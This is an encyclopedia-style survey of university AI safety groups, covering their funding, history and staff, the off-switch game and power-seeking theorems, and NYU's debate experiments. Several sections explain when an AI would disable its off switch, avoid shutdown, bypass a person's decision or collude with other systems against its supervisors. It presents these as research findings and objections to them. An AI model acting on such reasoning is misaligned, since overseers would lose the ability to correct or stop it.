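# AI safety and alignment research groups at universities

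## What a university AI safety group is and where the groups are

University AI safety groups are teams of professors, students and research staff who study how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Alignment is the part of AI safety that deals with making a system pursue what people intend. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who runs an alignment group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), defines the aim a little more broadly, saying that a system should act according to the goals and values of both its users and society. The two can conflict, for instance when a user wants help with something that would hurt other people.

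Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also employ many safety researchers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. University groups have smaller budgets and seldom train such models, but they award degrees and can study a company's model without having to sell it.

### How a group works

Most groups form around a principal investigator, the professor who leads the research, raises the money and supervises the students. In the United States, a new assistant professor typically has six or seven years to build a record before the university decides whether to grant tenure, which makes the post permanent. Another route, in Germany, is to become a junior research group leader. Florian Mai holds this position at the University of Bonn, where he heads the mAI alignment lab, a small team inside the lab of a senior professor, Lucie Flek.

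Doctoral students do much of the daily work of writing code, running experiments and drafting papers. A doctorate typically takes four to six years. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley lists both a first and a last year for 13 former students in *Our People*, and they took between four and seven years, with a median of five. That is a long time in this field, since a student who began in the autumn of 2021 chose a subject a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

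Postdoctoral researchers, or postdocs, have a doctorate and work on short fixed-term contracts. Carnegie Mellon University's *Post Doctoral Fellow* (2022) advertised a two-year post on moral AI, shared with Duke University, with a possible third year. Pay can be high despite the short contracts. ELLIS's *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026) advertised up to 12 fellowships at a new British lab with salaries of up to £84,663. Some groups also employ research engineers, who build and maintain the software that experiments need. Ian Baker, a research engineer at Berkeley, took the job after more than two decades in the software industry.

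Students join a group by gaining admission to its department. Hadfield-Menell asks prospective doctoral students to fill in a form, and typically cannot meet them outside MIT's standard admissions process. A professor who wants more students therefore needs places in the department as well as money.

The groups' money comes mainly from sponsored grants and gifts. A sponsored grant pays for a stated project, requires reports and usually includes a charge for the university's overheads, while a gift carries no contract for particular results. Gifts from independent donors supported the Berkeley centre, according to Russell's *Progress Report* (2023). In July 2026 Microsoft gave an alignment group at New York University (NYU) an unrestricted gift of $25,000, according to NYU (2026). That is less than one doctoral student costs in a year at most American universities. Companies can also pay to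 join a centre. Membership at Stanford costs $50,000, $150,000 or $300,000 a year, according to the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026).

Experiments on large models also need GPUs, the chips on which most AI models train and run. A university can buy them, rent time on them from a cloud company, or accept donated computing. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million worth of computing over five years to two new British labs, BOLD and SOFAIR, and to Imperial College London. Imperial had not said which of its departments or projects would benefit, according to Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Pledges $250M to UK AI Safety Research as Fears Grow* (2026) gives the sum in dollars in its headline and in pounds in its summary. Dollars are more likely, since Carrillo breaks the pledge down into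 $50 million a year.

### Labs, centres and neighbouring nonprofits

The simplest kind of group is one professor's lab. Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group is one example. It is part of MIT's Embodied Intelligence Group, which is part of a much larger computer science laboratory, so a student could count as a member of all three. Another example is Florian Tramèr's SPY Lab at ETH Zurich, whose members design attacks on machine learning systems to find out how badly the systems can fail, then use the results to make them safer.

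A centre brings together several professors, often from different departments. Stanford's centre has three co-directors, an executive director, at least 16 affiliated faculty in seven departments, 8 postdocs and visiting scholars, and more than 30 graduate students. The professors run their own research groups, and the centre adds seminars, an annual meeting and dealings with companies. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is part of the computer science department at the University of California, Berkeley, but its faculty list also includes professors at Cornell, Michigan and Princeton. CHAI's *Our Research* describes it as a hub for scholars in law, philosophy, economics and public health as well.

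Nonprofits near a university can employ people who work with its research groups but aren't on the university's payroll. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university groups, employs the executive assistant to Stuart Russell, CHAI's director. The assistant works inside CHAI on travel, events and press. Truthful AI, another Berkeley nonprofit, does its own research. Its head, Owain Evans, is a CHAI affiliate, but new members of his team often join through a six-month fellowship that doesn't involve a department or degree.

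### Growth since 2016

The first centres opened around 2016. Russell started CHAI that year (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2026) with a five-year grant from Open Philanthropy (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, 2016). The Future of Life Institute reported that CHAI's early plans centred on how a machine could learn what people value, for example by watching what they do. The plans also took into account that people are inconsistent and have limited powers of calculation, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to their values.

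The Stanford Center for AI Safety followed in 2018, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. At first it consisted of four professors and their research groups. Several of them worked on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets its specification. Stanford's researchers initially wanted to be able to trust machines that already existed or soon would, such as self-driving cars, while Berkeley's theorists were thinking about systems that nobody had built. Researchers at CoRe Safe AI, a newer centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describe the same split in their short history of the field.

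Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, gave the theorists something to test. Companies turned these models into chatbots by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. Students could then experiment with alignment on real systems and measure the results. The NYU Alignment Research Group took up this work in 2022, running experiments on language models to address longer-term concerns about very capable AI. The NYU Center for Data Science's *Jacob Pfau* describes the work of one of the group's doctoral students, who was then trying to demonstrate cases in which models fail to carry honest behaviour over to new situations.

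Existing researchers changed subject too. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Hadfield-Menell analysed idealised games between a person and a robot. The Algorithmic Alignment Group's *Research* for 2025 includes a paper on similar games, along with papers on deepfake video and the risks of open-weight models, which outsiders can download and alter. But not every researcher changed subject. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Vincent Conitzer opened the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab there in 2022 with a $3 million gift, to study how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people.

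Sam Bowman led the NYU group from 2022 to 2024 and now works at Anthropic, a frontier lab, on long-term leave from the university. On an older NYU page, he wrote that he would be on leave from 2022 until at least 2025, and that he was still advising research at NYU but taking no new students. NYU's July 2026 announcement names him as one of three leaders, with He He and Mengye Ren. Bowman is the better authority on his own job, so the other two professors probably run the group now. The group survived because it had other professors who could take over, including He He, who already supervised Pfau jointly with Bowman.

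Since 2023, universities have opened more centres and created posts with "safety" or "alignment" in the title. In September 2024, the US standards agency, NIST, awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a centre on testing and measuring AI systems. Gillian Hadfield, who holds a professorship of AI Alignment and Governance at Johns Hopkins University, heads the Normativity Lab (*Lab Members*). At the University of Illinois, Bo Li directs a Center of Safe and Responsible AI with seven research areas. Maksym Andriushchenko's group at ELLIS Tübingen has four doctoral students (*AI Safety and Alignment*).

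CoRe Safe AI, short for Conceptual Research on Safe AI, returned to theory. Its researchers welcome experiments on today's models but think that a field that studies only those models may miss later problems. The centre's home page gives no founding date. It includes an acknowledgement of Coefficient Giving, the name that the foundation Open Philanthropy adopted in November 2025, so that text is recent, though the centre may be older.

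The Bonn lab is very small but did a lot in its first year. Mai founded it on 1 January 2025 and started a reading group on AI safety in February. He announced a summer seminar on the ethics of artificial general intelligence, and in May he helped run a conference on AI risk in Leuven, Belgium. In August he and his collaborators posted a paper on preventing emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to misbehave in one narrow way starts to misbehave in many others. In October a course on alignment began, and Mai and Leonard Dung posted an analysis of whether different alignment methods would fail under the same conditions. Combining safeguards offers little protection if they fail together.

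Britain's newest labs are larger. Imperial College London opened one with the information company Thomson Reuters on 18 May 2026, under a five-year partnership on AI safety, reliability and social effects (Imperial College London, *Imperial and Thomson Reuters mark launch of five-year Frontier AI partnership*, 2026). In June the government announced £60 million over six years for two more. The Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), led by David Barber of University College London (UCL), will design open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, according to the state research funder UKRI. The British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), led by Jakob Foerster of Oxford, brings together Oxford, UCL and Imperial. BOLD's share of the funding is £30 million, according to Ntumba's *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*.

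BOLD plans to start with 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026). It has £2 million for hiring doctoral students, or about £111,000 each if the money covers only those 18. It is doubtful that BOLD is a safety lab. It lists safe operation among its aims, but its three programmes concern new ways to train AI, systems that learn and make discoveries alongside people, and robots that learn from limited data. Nvidia's October pledge is for research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, so some of BOLD's work may turn to that subject.

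Funders have also applied the label "safety" to existing work. According to Schmidt Sciences, a $10 million programme set up by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, AI Safety Science, supports Yoshua Bengio at the Mila institute in Quebec, Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton. Kolter is studying why attacks designed for one AI model often work on others, and his research has long focused on safety and robustness, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*.

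The table below lists fifteen groups. The information comes mostly from the groups' own pages and their universities' announcements. A dash means the founding year or leader is uncertain.

| Group | University | Founded | Leader in 2026 | Main line of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | UC Berkeley | 2016 | Stuart Russell | Theory of AI that provably benefits people |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | Stanford | 2018 | Clark Barrett, Grace Gao, Mykel Kochenderfer | Verification, autonomous vehicles and aircraft, language models |
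| Algorithmic Alignment Group | MIT | about 2021 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Learning from human feedback, model internals, oversight |
| NYU Alignment Research Group | New York University | 2022 | He He and Mengye Ren (NYU also lists Sam Bowman) | Experiments with language models |
| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab | Carnegie Mellon University | 2022 | Vincent Conitzer | Cooperation among AI systems and with people |
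| CoRe Safe AI | Carnegie Mellon | – | – | Concepts for future AI systems |
| Zico Kolter's research group | Carnegie Mellon University | – | Zico Kolter | Attacks that carry over between models |
| Center of Safe and Responsible AI | Illinois | – | Bo Li | Safer algorithms and mathematical guarantees |
| Normativity Lab | Johns Hopkins | – | Gillian Hadfield | Human norms, law and AI alignment |
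| SPY Lab | ETH Zurich | – | Florian Tramèr | Security, privacy and worst-case behaviour |
| AI Safety and Alignment group | ELLIS Tübingen | 2024 or later | Maksym Andriushchenko | AI safety and alignment |
| mAI alignment lab | Bonn | 2025 | Florian Mai | Oversight of complex tasks, emergent misalignment |
| Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab | Imperial College London | 2026 | – | Safety, reliability and social effects |
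| BOLD | Oxford, UCL, Imperial | 2026 | Jakob Foerster | New ways for AI to learn |
| SOFAIR | UCL, Cambridge, Oxford, Edinburgh | 2026 | David Barber | Open AI for common hardware |

### Why counts are uncertain

The number of university AI safety groups depends on what counts as "safety". Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* lists 39 graduate students with brief descriptions of their subjects. Seven work on lunar or satellite navigation, and only four mention alignment or language models. Navigation can be safety research in an older engineering sense, since an aircraft or car that mistakes its position may crash. It would not fit the definition used by the consultancy Arb Research, whose yearly review of the field covers technical work to stop future AI from having large unintended harmful effects. The review also leaves out security, misuse and policy, so it would miss much of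 the work at ETH Zurich and Johns Hopkins. Its writers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and warn that their picture of the field is inaccurate by an unknown amount.

Labels also change while the work stays much the same. Schmidt Sciences' grant entry *Florian Tramèr* lists his research under "AI Safety Science", while another of its entries, with nearly the same text, lists it under "Science of Trustworthy AI". At Imperial, researchers who studied the limits of anonymising data now present their work under the name AI Security and Privacy Lab. New names are often justified. For example, methods for attacking small image classifiers turned out to matter for chatbots that millions of people use. But each new name would increase a count of safety groups even if nobody had been hired.

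Web pages are an unreliable way to count these groups and their members because some pages are out of date. CHAI's people page still describes Hadfield-Menell as due to start at MIT in July 2021 and a psychologist as due to join Princeton in July 2018. Andriushchenko's biography on the Tübingen site describes him as a postdoc in Lausanne. Stanford's overview for companies was last updated in February 2026 but advertises a "next" annual meeting in September 2025.

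Some people appear on more than one list. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Conitzer leads his lab in Pittsburgh and is also a professor at Oxford. Rebekah Gelpí is a postdoc at both Johns Hopkins and Toronto. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists Atoosa Kasirzadeh as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon, a part-time scientist at Google DeepMind and an affiliate of a governance centre. Labs can also be counted twice, since BOLD's professors are combining labs they already had. Adding up the members of every group would therefore overstate the number of researchers, though out-of-date lists would omit some of the newest.

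The most direct evidence of what universities do well is the groups' research, which includes theorems, experiments, measurements of AI systems in use, policy studies and expert assessments. Evidence of what limits the groups comes mostly from grant records, disclosures of company ties, surveys of computing power, publication counts and data on students' later careers.

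## Mathematical theory at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley is best known for a mathematical theory of how a machine can help a person whose goals it doesn't fully know. Its director, Stuart Russell, objects to the usual way of building AI, in which engineers write down an objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. People often state their objectives badly. Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig gives the example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, which earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Russell also argues that a fixed objective gives a machine a reason to stay switched on, because it can't achieve the objective if it is off.

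Russell's remedy is to build machines that aim only to satisfy people's preferences but start out uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would have reason to ask questions, watch what people do and accept correction.

Several disciplines contribute to this work, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. At Berkeley, Pieter Abbeel works on robots that learn from demonstrations, and Anca Dragan works on robots that work alongside people. Michael Wellman at Michigan studies markets and games among software agents. Tom Griffiths at Princeton builds mathematical models of human thinking, which matter because the theory involves inferring people's goals from imperfect behaviour.

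The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) now covers much more than Russell's original theory. For its tenth annual workshop, in June 2026, it invited about 250 people to a conference ground in California and asked for posters on 15 subjects, including safeguards for language models, formal verification, AI governance and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. Its own researchers' interests are nearly as wide. Ben Plaut, a postdoc, studies how models handle unfamiliar inputs. Michael Cohen, another postdoc, has identified conditions under which an AI that plans far ahead would escape human control.

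### A game with a shared reward

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell helped to develop around 2000, infers what a person wants by assuming that their behaviour is close to the best way of getting it and finding the rewards that would explain that behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two flaws in using this method for alignment. The first is that a robot that copied a person's goals would want coffee for itself, when it ought to want the person to have coffee. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of serving the person. The harder problem is that people behave differently when they are teaching. Someone showing a robot how to make coffee might stop to point out the spare supplies, which helps the robot learn but delays the coffee.

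Their solution was to treat the person and the robot as partners in a game. At each step, both see the state of the world, s, and choose an action. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the human's action, a_R is the robot's action and θ (theta) stands for the person's preferences. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, and updates it as it watches the person act. The world then moves to a new state and the process repeats, with later rewards counting for less. Because they share a reward, both benefit when the robot learns θ, which gives the person a reason to teach the robot.

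In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, in any mix, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the person slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that started with every value of θ equally likely would infer that she likes paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own work, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for this strategy, because it assumes that people act as they would alone.

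*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives another reason why watching may not be enough. Sometimes every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. A robot that sees such an action can't be sure which goal the person has, even if she never makes a mistake. For example, suppose only action x is best for goal A, while x and y are tied for best for goal B. A robot that began with even odds and saw x should put the probability of goal A at two-thirds.

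Games in which the players have different information are usually very hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that their game reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker, and that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its beliefs about θ. But the number of actions to consider still grew exponentially with the number of possible preferences. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. They could then solve larger games, in which the person did teach the robot and the robot treated her actions as lessons.

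### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the same approach to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that would bring a person some benefit u, which could be negative. The robot doesn't know u, but it has a probability distribution over the possible values. It has three options:

- It can act at once, which is worth the average value of u, written E[u].
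- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, meaning that it proposes the action and waits for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

A person who judges perfectly will allow the action if u is positive and press the switch if u is negative. Deferring is then worth E[max(u, 0)], the average of u after replacing every negative value with zero. This is at least as large as both E[u] and 0, so the robot can't do better by disabling its switch. If the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both alternatives.

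Suppose u is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. This is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. If she pressed the switch at random, e would be 0.5 and deferring would be worth only 1, which is less than acting. The robot would then have the same reason to guard against the switch as against any other random shutdown.

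The limit of 0.4 is also the probability that the action is harmful. In general, if the possible gain and loss are the same size and the robot would otherwise act, it should defer only when the person's error rate, e, is lower than its own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 99% sure the action is beneficial should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time. A robot that is certain that u is +10 gets 10 by acting and 10(1 − e) by deferring, so it gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge and loses by deferring to anyone else.

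Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes refuse to defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also found that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies will defer more readily but do less good, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

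Their analysis of human error assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and proves that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon studied a person who reasons imperfectly and sends the robot messages about what she wants. They too found that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

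### Objections to the off-switch result

The robot's prior has to come from its designers, who may get it wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which errors in the programmed reward function remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the example above, a bug that made the robot 99.9% sure that a harmful action was good would leave it deferring to almost nobody. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on fewer components, such as one small module that engineers have verified. This objection is serious because people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake.

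Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raised a related problem that they call fully updated deference. A robot defers to people because they know something it doesn't, but if it observed them until it had learned everything it could, it would have no more reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed part of this difficulty. In their game, the switch is the robot's only source of information about u. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

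If the robot has learned people's preferences correctly, this does little harm, because it will do what they want anyway. It is dangerous if the robot's prior rules out their true preferences. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only of the colour. It would accept advice about the colour, but if its prior gave no weight to the possibility that people don't want paperclips, no amount of observation would change its plan. The theorems assume a prior broad enough to include what people actually want, so both objections depend on whether designers can write one.

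CHAI's own researchers found another limit. The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each side sees only part of the situation. In one example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant's code works with only one version, equally likely to be either, and only the assistant knows which. The table shows the payoff from running the code. Not running it is worth 0.

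| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should allow the code on version 2.0, where the average payoff is +2, and refuse on version 1.0, where it is −1, for an overall average of 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to 7/4. So when the person is perfectly rational, the best policy is one in which the assistant sometimes acts without asking.

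Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the assistant's best policy is to run one type of code without asking. Letting the assistant send more messages can also make it defer less often. An assistant that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer.

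The last result is the most worrying for very capable systems, which might know far more than their users. But it holds only if the assistant has exactly the person's goals, in which case bypassing her in the file example is good for her. In practice, an assistant with the wrong goals might bypass her too, and she couldn't tell which kind she had from that behaviour alone. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking has no downside, that the person is rational and that there is only one decision to make.

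### The power-seeking theorems

The off-switch game is about a machine that tries to serve a person. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what a capable machine would do if its goal could be almost anything. Alexander Turner was at Oregon State University, and two of his co-authors were at Berkeley. CHAI lists one of the two, Andrew Critch, as a part-time research scientist.

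They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among states and receives a reward in each one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from then on, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

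V* is the total reward an optimal policy would collect, and γ (gamma) is the weight the agent gives to future rewards. R(s) is the reward for the current state, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state from which the agent can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

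The theorems compare two actions across every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. An action "tends" to be optimal if, for any reward function, it is better than the alternative in at least as many of these assignments as it is worse. For example, an agent might have to end up in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six possible assignments, and the best policy avoids it in the other four. With 100 possible end states, the best policy would avoid shutdown in 99% of assignments. Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind, and conclude that agents maximising their average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

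The proofs assume a finite world, an agent that can see all of it, and an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli published a sequel that dropped all three assumptions. They rely instead on the training process being retargetable, meaning that engineers could point it at many different goals, and argue that for most of those goals it would produce an agent that seeks power.

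Some philosophers doubt that the theorems justify the fears people base on them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, proposes replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around freely but never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions would now favour entering Dreamland. If agents would in fact enter, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because a clever agent would value all those similar states in much the same way, then counting states isn't a good way to predict whether agents will avoid shutdown either.

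Thorstad also argues that an agent maximises the rewards it has, not shuffled versions of them, so the count is weak evidence of what any particular agent will do. He adds that finding power useful is very different from wanting to disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

Turner himself later wrote that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about alignment, and that the 2019 paper was wrong to treat reward as what a trained system tries to get. He argued that rewards during training mainly control how strongly each example changes the system, and that the system may end up with quite different goals. He is still proud of the original paper, but thinks the sequel is more likely to apply to real systems.

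These criticisms leave the proofs intact but weaken the case for using them to predict what trained systems will do. Such predictions would also require knowing which goals training tends to produce. The theorems give every shuffled version of a reward function equal weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice.

### Conceptual research at Carnegie Mellon

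Theorists at Carnegie Mellon University are trying to update early theory, which relied on abstract notions of agents, the pursuit of power and "intelligence explosions", in which AI rapidly improves itself. CoRe Safe AI uses the term "conceptual research" for work that rethinks these notions in light of recent progress, to identify important features of future AI systems that aren't visible in today's.

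Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab does conceptual work too. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2023) said that the lab was especially interested in "tragedies of algorithmic interaction", in which each system pursues its own objective and all end up worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, the classic example, two players might get 3 each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so rational players both defect.

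AI systems may be able to avoid mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma in a way that people can't. In *Vincent Conitzer*, published by the Future of Life Institute, Conitzer argues that designers can make AI agents fundamentally unlike human ones, and that this approach is often overlooked. For instance, if two programs could read each other's code, each player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Neither player could gain by submitting something else, because the other program would defect, leaving the player who switched with a payoff of at most 1 instead of 3. The same ability could be dangerous if AI systems used it to cooperate against the people supervising them.

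### Applying the theorems to language models

The off-switch theorem applies to a robot with an explicit probability distribution over what a person wants. Nobody writes such a distribution into a language model, which learns its behaviour from examples. A chatbot may ask what a user meant, as an uncertain robot would, but researchers would have to test separately whether it would also let a person switch it off.

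Theorems are more useful for ruling out general claims. The file-deletion game, for example, is a counterexample to the intuitive claim that an AI with the right goals would always let a rational person overrule it. Experiments on language models could show how often such situations arise in practice, but they could not make the general claim true.

Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a scenario Russell had used as a warning. The model refused, for sensible moral reasons. The refusal is good evidence that it understood the request better than a machine with a crude fixed objective would. It is much weaker evidence about what a more capable model would do with real power, since a model can describe good behaviour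 without behaving well.

In the off-switch game, deferring to people is worthwhile only if they judge the machine's proposals well enough. In the worked example, they had to be right more than 60% of the time. Researchers can measure how often people misjudge a language model's work, and whether help from other models makes them more accurate.

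## Experiments with human judges at New York University

People find it harder to judge an AI system's work when the system knows more than they do. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk to alignment researchers, Bowman (2023) imagined asking a language model to suggest drugs for a new disease. The model might draw on more research than any person could read, but its answer would not be much use if nobody could tell whether to trust it. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people judge AI work they couldn't check unaided.

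Such methods are hard to test on questions nobody can answer, because there is no way to check whether the method found the right answer. Researchers therefore use an approach called sandwiching. They choose questions that experts can answer, give them to judges who know less, and provide help from a knowledgeable but unreliable adviser. If the judges come close to the experts' accuracy, the same method might let experts supervise a system that knows more than they do. The judges have to know less than the adviser, because a judge who already knew the answers would score well even if the method was bad.

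Sam Bowman started the NYU Alignment Research Group in 2022 with about a dozen researchers. In his founding post, he warned that a model trained to be truthful might learn to repeat whatever its developers believe. He considered a worldwide halt to research on powerful AI, but thought it would require unprecedented surveillance and sacrifice the benefits. He chose alignment because many of its open problems resembled the language research he already did. The group planned to study sandwiching, whether honesty learned on easy questions carries over to hard ones, and how far a model's stated reasoning can differ from its behaviour.

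It also planned to test debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed in 2018. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge decides which is right. The proposal depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie.

### Two early failures

The first experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, with supporting quotations. Writers earned a bonus of $0.10 when they argued for the right answer and a judge chose it, and $0.50 when they did the same with a wrong answer, which is harder to defend.

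The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with each story. They saw only the story for some questions, the story and quotations for others, and the story, quotations and arguments for the rest. The quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't. On the largest group of questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments and had ignored them.

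Parrish and colleagues suspected that arguments written separately couldn't expose each other's flaws, so they added counter-arguments in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The judges were the best 16 of 32 from a pilot. They had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. Without arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% and wrong 20.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. The arguments still had no significant effect when the researchers rewarded abstaining more generously.

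### Debaters from the university team

In the group's next experiment, judges depended much more on the debaters. Judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) saw only the short passages of the story that the debaters chose to quote. They could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate.

The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from NYU's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers and may reward those that only sound true.

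Judges gave a probability for each answer and received a score of log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1. After continuing twice, a judge who was 80% sure of the right answer would score about −0.42, and one who was 95% sure of the wrong answer would score about −4.42.

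| Condition | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

With human debaters, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and debate took about two-thirds as many words. Michael and colleagues estimate that the best possible accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as right. In every condition except human debate, however, the average judge would have scored higher by calling the question a toss-up at the start. Judges were overconfident when they were more than 90% sure, which the scoring rule penalizes heavily.

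Debate made no clear difference to judges' accuracy with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving them. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants were much better at deception and fooled the judge 40% of the time when they argued for the wrong answer. Debate may therefore become more useful as models become more persuasive.

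In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, which a better debater might have found. Judges ended a third of the wrongly judged debates too early, which a rule requiring another round could prevent.

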